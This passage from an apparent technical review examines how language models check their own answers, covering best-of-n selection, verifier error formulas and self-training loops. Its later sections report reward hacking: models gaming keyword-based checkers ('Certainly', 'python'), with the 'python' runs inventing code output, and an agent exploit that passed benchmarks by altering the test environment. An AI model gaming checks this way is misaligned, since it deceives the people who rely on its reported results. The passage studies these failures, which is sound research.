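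The wrong answers also differed between the studies. In Song and colleagues' test, each model judged its own mistakes, which were already plausible to it. Davidson and colleagues made up the wrong answers, for example by changing a share price by up to 2% or a basketball score by up to ten points. One of their control questions about the invented facts was whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that claim just because the two names never appeared together in its training data.

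In a fourth set of real facts, how well the models rejected wrong answers depended on which wrong answers they were shown. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. The difference faded as the interval grew to five weeks.

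Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a natural case of a model accepting both an old and a new answer. But the models may instead remember dates imprecisely, which would make them about equally likely to accept songs from earlier and later weeks. Gemini 3 Flash showed this pattern, but GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training a model on invented facts and, at each stage of training, asking it to judge both its own wrong answers and randomly chosen wrong answers. If the choice of wrong answers explains the conflict, the model should reject the random ones much more often than its own. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether filtering improved their models' answers.

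### Matters of taste

A short story has no answer key, so researchers have to use some judge's preferences instead. Any gap they measure is relative to that judge.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each write several stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and keep the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others and preferred the chosen one more than half the time, even when the Qwen model had only two stories to choose from. The preference was stronger when there were more stories to choose from and when the larger model did the choosing.

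The experiment treated GPT-5.2's judgments as correct, so the apparent generation-verification gap shows only that the small models agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than chance. They might do so because they recognise good writing, or because all three models favour the same superficial features, such as length.

The researchers next trained Qwen3-4B on comparisons made by a fixed copy of itself, using criteria from a hand-written rubric. Three other models then compared the trained model's stories with the original's. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65% and Claude 4.5 Opus 59%. But Claude no longer preferred the trained model when it scored the stories against a rubric instead of comparing them. It gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the original 40.8.

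Human readers are a better standard, but an incomplete one. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had independently picked the trained model's story 70.5% of the time regardless of quality, so they clearly shared some standards. Even so, a verifier that always matched the majority would disagree with an individual annotator about 10% of the time on average.

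The human preferences are indirect evidence that the model's own judgments contained useful information, since training on those judgments improved the model. But people wrote the criteria, so some of that information came from outside the model.

A story can also meet a criterion without being good. When the researchers trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on that criterion, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

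Some open-ended tasks have criteria that are easier to check. The researchers applied the same method to HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, where one criterion is whether a reply lists all the side effects of any treatment it suggests. Marking each reply separately improved the model's score by 13.4%, nearly as much as the 14.6% from comparing replies in pairs. In fiction, where a criterion might be whether the plot has a clear structure, using separate marks instead of comparisons reduced the trained model's win rate against the original from 73.9% to 55.7%. The model seems to have been better at telling which of two stories was stronger than at marking each one consistently.

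## Choosing the best of many answers

A user normally wants one answer, not a filtered set. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ. A verifier then accepts, rejects or scores each one. The system submits the answer with the highest score or, if the verifier only accepts and rejects, one of the accepted answers. Majority voting uses no verifier and submits the most common final answer.

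The method succeeds only if at least one of the n answers is correct and the system picks a correct one. Coverage measures only the first condition. It can't fall as n grows, because an extra answer never removes a correct one. The accuracy of the chosen answer can level off far below coverage, and sometimes it falls as n grows.

### Coverage and accuracy

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with all 10,000. They also tried selecting one answer by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. The accuracy of all three methods levelled off at around 100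 answers. The largest improvement any of them made between 100 and 10,000 answers was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Results were much better on tasks with an automatic check. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests were used to pick out the successful attempts and to score them, and a developer with a new bug may not have such tests.

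Coverage can also overstate what a model can do, because it counts lucky guesses. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. In data from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an 8B Llama model reached 95.2% coverage on GPQA with 100 answers per question, while the much stronger 70B model reached only 81.0%. This is probably because the weaker model's answers vary more, so they hit the right option by accident more often.

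Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct GSM8K answers and found that over 90% of it was sound. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) reports a very different result for a fine-tuned 7B model on 441 geometry problems, most of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. A single answer from the model was correct 24.2% of the time. With 16 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 68.9% of problems, and a vote weighted by a verifier's scores chose a correct answer for 38.0%.

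They then had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind one correct answer to each of 195 problems, without telling it that the answer was correct. It judged the reasoning sound in 12 cases and refuted it in 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. A verifier that judges reasoning would be right to reject most of these solutions, so part of the gap between coverage and accuracy is not caused by verifiers making mistakes.

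### Deriving the success formula

The formula given earlier for a verifier that accepts or rejects takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the generator's accuracy on a question, τ the true acceptance rate and φ the false acceptance rate. An answer is correct and accepted with probability τp, and wrong but accepted with probability φ(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a share

s = τp + φ(1 − p)

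of all answers. It rejects all n of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so there is at least one accepted answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An accepted answer picked at random is correct with probability τp/s. Multiplying the two gives

success = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 13.5% of all answers (s = 0.135), and sampling ten answers gives a 51% chance of success. As n grows, coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct, approaches 100%, but success approaches only τp/s, or 67%. Selection can therefore raise accuracy by at most 57 points, which is the generation-verification gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same term for the shortfall between success and coverage, which here approaches 33 points.

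| Generator accuracy | False acceptance rate | Success, n = 10 | Success, n = 100 | Ceiling | Coverage, n = 10 | Coverage, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 51% | 67% | 67% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 7% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 56% | 80% | 80% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/φ, which is 18 in the first two rows. In the first row, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, so the ceiling is 67%. For a generator that is right only once in a hundred tries, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, so the ceiling is 15%. Halving the false acceptance rate doubles the odds, which lifts the first row's ceiling to 80%. Accepting every correct answer instead of 90% would lift it only to 69%.

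False acceptances have little effect on success when n is small. With three answers, success in the first row is 23.5%, and it would be 24.6% if the verifier rejected every wrong answer. Iyengar proves that this difference never exceeds nφ. A trial with only a few answers per question can therefore make a verifier look almost perfect even if its ceiling is low.

### The ceiling on voting

Majority voting also has a ceiling, which Bay and Yearick (2026) derive from the law of large numbers in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of samples n grows, the most common answer in the sample becomes the answer the model is most likely to give, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

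A vote among a model's answers can be right even on a question that the model usually gets wrong. In the earlier sharpening example, where a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, the vote is right 40% of the time with one sampled answer, 35% with three and about 2% with 101. Coverage on that question still approaches 100% as more answers are sampled.

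Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on voting with 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. The model was right about 27% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the problems that voting got right were ones where the model's wrong answers were spread across different values. With the GSM8K answers that Brown and colleagues had collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage was 100% and voting reached 87%.

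In both cases average accuracy levelled off and did not clearly fall. The paper's title therefore describes individual questions better than whole benchmarks. To beat the vote, a system needs a verifier that can recognise correct answers even when they are rare.

### Asking the same verifier again

If false acceptances limit performance, one remedy is to ask the verifier several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the verifier's mistakes are random. For example, if it has an independent 30% chance of accepting any wrong answer each time it is asked, the majority of nine verdicts accepts only 10% of wrong answers.

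But a model judging the same answer again tends to repeat its verdict, as earlier experiments showed. Iyengar therefore gives each answer its own probability of acceptance. A 30% false acceptance rate could mean that the verifier always accepts 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the rest, in which case repetition changes nothing. It could also mean that the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers 60% of the time and never accepts the others. Taking the majority of nine verdicts on each answer then raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 37%.

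Repetition can also raise the true acceptance rate. It lowers the ceiling only when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In Iyengar's eight-judge experiment, using nine verdicts instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH problems but left the average ceiling almost unchanged, at 72%. On GPQA, it raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Success on GPQA rose by 1.2 points with four answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64 answers.

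### Combining weak verifiers

Combining different verifiers can help more than repeating the same one, provided the system can estimate how reliable each one is. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that averaging the scores of ten leading reward models selected worse answers than a majority vote. Their system, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

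Measuring each verifier's accuracy directly would take many labelled answers, so Weaver estimates it from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, then

share of answers both accept = p·τ₁τ₂ + (1 − p)·φ₁φ₂.

Counting the left-hand side doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Each pair of verifiers gives such an equation, and with enough pairs Weaver can estimate all the error rates. It then combines the verdicts on an answer much as in the worked example. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by that verifier's τ/φ, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − τ)/(1 − φ). Weaver still needs a few labelled questions to estimate p and to turn the reward models' scores into verdicts.

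The researchers drew 100 answers per question on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives the average results.

| Generator | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage | Share of the distance from vote to coverage that Weaver closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% | 32% |

With the 70B generator, Weaver slightly outperformed a single answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7%. Weaver closed much less of the gap for the 8B generator. It used only verifiers with up to 8 billion parameters there, and correct answers were rarer, which lowers the maximum accuracy that verifiers with given error rates can reach. Lucky guesses probably also inflated the 8B model's coverage.

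These gains require a lot of computation and may not be reliable. Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes 3,300 judgments per question. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small model to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy. A more basic problem is that verifiers share mistakes. When several accept a wrong answer for the same reason, the calculation counts their verdicts as separate evidence.

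The result on GPQA needs particular caution. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1%, but only 52.0% when they gave every verifier the same fixed threshold. Iyengar used Weaver scores from the public release and always submitted the answer with the highest score. This method scored 86–93% on MATH problems but only about 43% on GPQA, less than with a single judge. He used at most 64 answers per question instead of 100, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 30 points.

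### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

Every check uses computing power that could have produced another answer. Even when checking each answer several times improves the choice among a fixed set, it may be better to draw more answers and check each one once. Iyengar proposes using a small pilot study to decide. A developer draws answers to questions with known solutions, measures how the error rates vary between questions, and uses the success formula to predict the result of each possible plan.

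Across several benchmarks, the plans chosen this way came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting. When a judgment took as much compute as an answer, always judging once was nearly ideal for MATH problems but fell 2.6 points short on GPQA. Always judging nine times fell 1.7 points short on MATH problems and 3.8 on GPQA, because it left too little compute for new answers.

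The best verifier threshold also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, an agent fixed 32.5% of bugs with one attempt. Accepting only fixes that a verifier gave at least a 50% probability of success lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best results came from using no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

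The formula also suggests that the system can save computing power by stopping as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, because a random choice among accepted answers is no better than the first one. In a simulation based on measured error rates for programming problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computing power. Using the saved computing power on still unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

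A pilot has to be repeated when the generator changes, because stronger generators tend to make errors that are harder to detect. It also requires questions that have known answers and resemble the questions the system will face.

### When the highest score is misleading

In the formula for accepted answers, more sampling never lowers the chance of success, but it can when the system always submits the highest-scoring answer. Success then depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one is correct, but also that one is a wrong answer the scorer greatly overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation or reward hacking.

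Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the classic measurement in 2022. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they used one reward model to select or train for high-scoring answers and a separate one as the reference for quality. As they optimised harder, the two scores diverged. True quality typically peaks and then falls, as it does in training against a fixed scorer.

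An imperfect scorer does not always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's true quality, which makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* reproduced the decline in a small artificial task, writing short programs from six arithmetic operations. The learned scorer used only a program's length and which operations and neighbouring pairs of operations it contained. The share of test cases passed by its chosen programs peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 with 2,048, barely above the 0.08 for a random program. Running the programs and choosing the best one raised the share to 0.83. In a larger set of possible programs, the share for the learned scorer's choices levelled off but did not fall.

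Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, with means μ꜀ and μ𝓌 and standard deviations σ꜀ and σ𝓌 for correct and wrong answers. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). When n is small, the higher mean usually wins. When n is large, the wider spread wins, even if its mean is lower. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the two maximum scores meet at roughly

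n* = exp((μ꜀ − μ𝓌)² / (2(σ𝓌 − σ꜀)²)).

For example, suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.75 lowers n* from about 3,000 to about 35. The formula is a crude approximation, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the spread of the wrong answers' scores.

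Yano and colleagues then used six newer reward models to score the answers collected by Brown and colleagues, which covered 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If scores follow bell curves, as the analysis assumes, this pattern eventually causes accuracy to decline as n grows, though the decline may begin only at an impractically large n. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy on the sets of answers where more sampling was harmful.

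Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often choosing the highest score actually backfires. They rank the answers to a question by score and let Q(u) be the true accuracy of those at position u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The accuracy of best-of-n selection is then

accuracy = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

an average of Q(u) that gives more weight to the top as n grows. With 64 answers, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of the range. Accuracy can fall with n only if Q turns downwards somewhere, and a decline at large n requires a downturn near the top. A few badly overrated answers can therefore do great harm while hardly changing the scorer's average performance.

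Thirteen reward models were tested on five benchmarks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions involved short programming tasks. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when it chose between two answers and had fallen by 5.9 points when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than a random pick as soon as they had two answers to choose from, and 7.6 to 17.1 points worse with 32.

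Gui and colleagues also had four reward models score 256 answers per mathematics problem. None showed a statistically clear decline when they were given both the question and the answer. So over-optimisation seems to be uncommon with current reward models at ordinary sample sizes, but severe where it occurs. A test with 32 or 256 answers cannot rule out a decline at 10,000, because a fault confined to the top 0.01% of answers would almost never show up in the smaller samples.

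A simple precaution for developers with some labelled answers is to check whether the top-scoring ones are correct and to limit n if they are not. Gui and colleagues chose the limits on half the data and tested them on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, the limits raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six problem cases. An ordinary measure of how well each reward model ranked all the answers predicted where a limit would help almost as accurately as the check of the top scores did.

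## Training a model on answers it has checked itself

Best-of-n selection improves one answer and leaves the model as it was, so a developer pays for the sampling and checking again with every new question. Training can build the improvement into the model. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a set.
2. The same model judges them.
3. The developer trains the model on the answers it accepted, or trains it to prefer those to the ones it rejected.
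4. The new model starts again at step 1.

No answer key enters the loop, so the model's verdicts are the only guide to which answers it should imitate.

### What one round can gain

Song and colleagues give three conditions for improvement. The answers to a question must differ in quality, the verdicts must favour the better ones, and training must make the model's new answers about as good as the filtered set. If training falls short of the filtered set's accuracy by at most ε, then

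accuracy after training ≥ accuracy before + gap − ε.

When the gap is zero, the accepted answers are no better than the rest, so filtering gives the model nothing to learn from. Qwen-1.5 7B has an accuracy of 53.2% on GSM8K and a gap of 4.07 points when it checks answers with yes-or-no verdicts. If training made the model match the accepted answers exactly, its accuracy would reach 57.2%.

After one round of training, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than this sum allows. Song and colleagues traced the extra points to formatting. GSM8K's strict marking requires answers in a set form, and before training the models sometimes gave the right number in the wrong form. After one round, strict and lenient marking gave matching scores because the models had learned the required form, so the extra points don't measure how well the models check answers.

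Accuracy can rise even when the training signal is wrong or random. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to agree with its own most common answer on 32 problems, chosen because that answer was nearly always wrong. Its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose, probably because greater confidence helped on problems where its most common answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* describes a more extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with true labels. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

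A higher score after self-training is weak evidence of a generation-verification gap. It is safer to measure the gap before training, by having the model filter its own answers and comparing the accuracy of the ones it keeps with the accuracy of the full set.

### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The 7B model's coverage with a few answers per question rose from round to round, but its coverage with many answers fell. The models were becoming more reliable on a single attempt while losing some correct answers they had occasionally produced before. Both patterns also appeared on MATH.

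A hypothetical example with two questions shows how the same training process can make a model more accurate on one and less accurate on the other. On the first question, the model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. On the second, it is right 10% of the time and usually makes a mistake that passes its own check, so it accepts 90% of its wrong answers and only 60% of its right ones. If each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of right and wrong answers it accepted, and the acceptance rates never change, each round triples the odds of a right answer to the first question and cuts the odds for the second by a third.

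| Rounds completed | Accuracy, first question | Accuracy, second question | Average accuracy | Gap | Average chance of a correct answer in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 35.0% | 9.4 points | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 7% | 44.4% | 4.5 points | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 5% | 48.9% | 1.5 points | 89% |
| 3 | 98% | 3% | 50.4% | 0.3 points | 82% |

The gap closes even though the verifier is as good as at the start. Once nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, filtering has little left to separate. Coverage falls because of the second question, where the verifier rates the common mistake higher than the rare correct answer. Real training can lose a rare correct answer faster, because a limited sample may not contain it.

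Song and colleagues suggest that losing rare correct answers may cause the stall, and a further experiment supports this. Coverage did not decline when they filtered the 7B model's answers with true labels, but it still fell when the 72B model did the filtering, because the larger model also approved some wrong answers. So a stronger verifier does not prevent the loss if it still favours a wrong answer on some questions.

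How the model is asked for a verdict affects how quickly the gap closes. When it labelled answers immediately, without writing reasons, the gap vanished after one round. These labels tend to push accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100% at once, whereas verdicts with written reasons raise accuracy slightly on most questions.

### Self-checking compared with true labels

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the benefit of an answer key a model can get by checking its own answers. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. There are four possibilities with two people and 256 with eight.

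The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people. Each model wrote eight answers to a puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. An answer counted as accepted or rejected only if enough of its verdicts agreed. The researchers then trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. In a variant with revision, the model also explained what was wrong with a rejected answer and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The table shows average accuracy on new puzzles with two to eight people.

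| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

With revision, the 12B model gained 87% as much as it did from true labels, while the 1B model gained almost nothing. The Gemma figures for training on a model's own verdicts are generous because they come from the best of four acceptance thresholds, and the other three made the 1B model worse.

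Qi and colleagues attribute the 1B model's failure mainly to its tendency to reject correct answers. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 32% of the right ones, while the 4B model accepted 52%. But the 1B model also accepted 30% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 42% of the wrong ones, a ten-point difference that is within the margin of error for a sample this small. After one round of training, the 4B model was clearly better at checking too, accepting 62% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones.

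How much revision helps also depends on the model's ability. When the 4B model revised 100 answers once, it corrected 27 wrong ones and made 12 right ones wrong. The 1B model introduced about as many errors as it removed.

Repeating the loop brought smaller and smaller gains. The 4B model rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. When the researchers used true labels instead of the model's own verdicts in the third round, it reached 52.6%. The model could therefore still improve, but its own verdicts no longer provided much useful information.

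Coverage did not fall, whereas it did in the GSM8K experiments. The 4B model solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once in 32 tries before training and 78.8% after three rounds. The two studies differ in task, training method and number of samples, so the reason for the different results is unclear. But neither found that training on self-checked answers let a model solve many new problems. This would be expected if the training mainly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

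### From easy puzzles to hard ones

Training on two- and three-person puzzles helped only a little with larger ones. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round of training and to about 20% after further rounds. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model does not reliably learn to solve much harder problems from its own feedback.

However, training with true labels on the same easy puzzles raised accuracy on the hard ones only to 21.4%. One round of self-checking raised accuracy 54% as much as true labels did on puzzles with two or three people, and 65% as much on those with six to eight. Most of the failure to carry over to hard puzzles therefore seems to come from training on easy ones rather than from self-checking. Harder training puzzles helped more when the labels were true. After one round of self-checking on the easy puzzles,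 a second round on four- and five-person puzzles brought accuracy on the largest puzzles to 29.8% with true labels and 20.6% with self-checking.

Gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. The researchers trained the 4B model on its own verdicts for 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Its score rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, but did not rise on GSM8K.

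### Small models that did improve

The 1B model's failure suggests that a model needs a minimum level of ability for self-training to work, but other researchers have reported success with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues cite three examples, R-Zero, EMPO and INTUITOR, and suggest that the results depend on the task or the model family.

R-Zero and EMPO reward answers that agree with the model's other answers, and INTUITOR rewards confidence, so none of the three methods requires the model to judge its own answer. A model that is poor at judging can still benefit if its most common answers tend to be right. Even a wrong majority answer does limited harm at first. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers did not match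 the wrong majority answer and so rightly earned nothing.

Results also look better in short experiments than in long ones. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 problems with majority voting, the model initially did as well as it did when trained with true labels. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. Runs on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse.

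The same researchers found that a small model can learn from its own verdicts if checking is easy enough. In Countdown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24, checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% on these puzzles. The base version improved with one checking prompt but not with another. Any minimum requirement therefore seems to be how informative the model's verdicts are on the task, which parameter count indicates only roughly.

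Results may also depend on the model family. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, whose scores can rise even with random rewards.

### Which verifier errors do the most harm

The standard training method for reasoning models samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If a verifier's errors are random, a right answer earns an average reward of τ and a wrong one earns φ. The difference, τ − φ, determines how strongly training favours right answers. Random errors weaken the signal but do not reverse it as long as τ is larger than φ.

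*Checking the Checkers*, which compares 58 studies, finds that models often improve even when many of the rewards are wrong. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, and in a study with a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

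Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by deliberately adding faults to a perfect checker for decimal sums. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

- **Rejecting correct answers in English** delayed learning but did not stop it. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the program detecting the language.
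- **Accepting answers close to the right one** made progress stall. Within about 50 steps nearly every answer earned a reward, so the rewards no longer distinguished right from wrong.
- **Accepting any answer containing "Certainly"** also made progress stall. The models opened with the word and then mostly reasoned properly.
- **Accepting any answer containing "python"** destroyed the skill. The models wrote code they could not run and invented its output. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker and 64.3% for "Certainly".

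The two keywords had such different effects because the model already used them in different ways. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases and found that a phrase's effect depended on how often it already appeared in the model's answers and on whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, while rare phrases that appeared in worse answers disappeared before the model learned to exploit them.

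A verifier's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts the harm it will do. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction.

Similar failures occur with ordinary verifiers. When a model was trained against one language-model judge, 94% of its outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. Programs that check answers can be vulnerable too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks for software agents without solving any task, because the agent could alter the environment where the official tests ran. But some faulty tests do little damage. In one programming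 study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, because the model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

Self-checking is especially vulnerable to harmful errors because the wrong answers a model accepts are often mistakes it already makes. In one training run that used majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

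Occasional outside checks can prevent much of this. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, training that had stalled recovered most of its lost progress. They had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. In another study in *Checking the Checkers*, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

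### Training the verifier as well

As a generator improves, its mistakes become harder for a fixed verifier to spot. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares training the generator alone with training the verifier as well. The fixed verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, and training both gave better results on all five benchmarks.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier and a generator of written proofs in turn, with the stated aim of keeping the gap open. Their loop started with a good deal of information from outside the model:

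- 17,503 proof problems from mathematics competitions
- a written marking scheme, with a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw
- scores that mathematicians gave to a sample of the model's proofs
- scores that mathematicians gave to the verifier's reports on such proofs.

A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while making up the errors it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used the scored reports to train a second checker, which judged whether the reported errors were real. Adding the second checker's judgments to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker.

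The generator then learned from the verifier's scores. About three quarters of its reward depended on the proof and the rest on how accurately it assessed its own work. Without this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

As the generator improved, the verifier more often missed errors on a single reading. The researchers therefore had it read each new proof many times and used the second checker to check any errors it reported. A proof with enough confirmed reports received the lowest score the verifier had given it. If no reading found a genuine error, the proof received full marks. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to human experts or left them out. They trained the next verifier on these labels, which replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds.

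This works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is a generation-verification gap within checking. The method fails when an error goes unnoticed in every reading, because the flawed proof then enters the training data with full marks. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

According to expert markers, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Because the results relied on this selection as well as on training, they do not show how much the repeated training of the verifier contributed.

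Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to train a system without human labels. One part of the system sets increasingly difficult tasks, another solves them and a third judges the answers. The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the researchers assume which answer in each pair is better based on how the system produced it. They rank the solver's answer above the task-setter's, and an answer that the solver built by splitting the problem into parts above one it wrote in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues found that training the judge was the main reason the system kept improving. These assumed rankings are the outside information in the loop, and on any task where they are wrong, the judge learns to prefer the worse answer.

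## People as checkers, alone and with AI help

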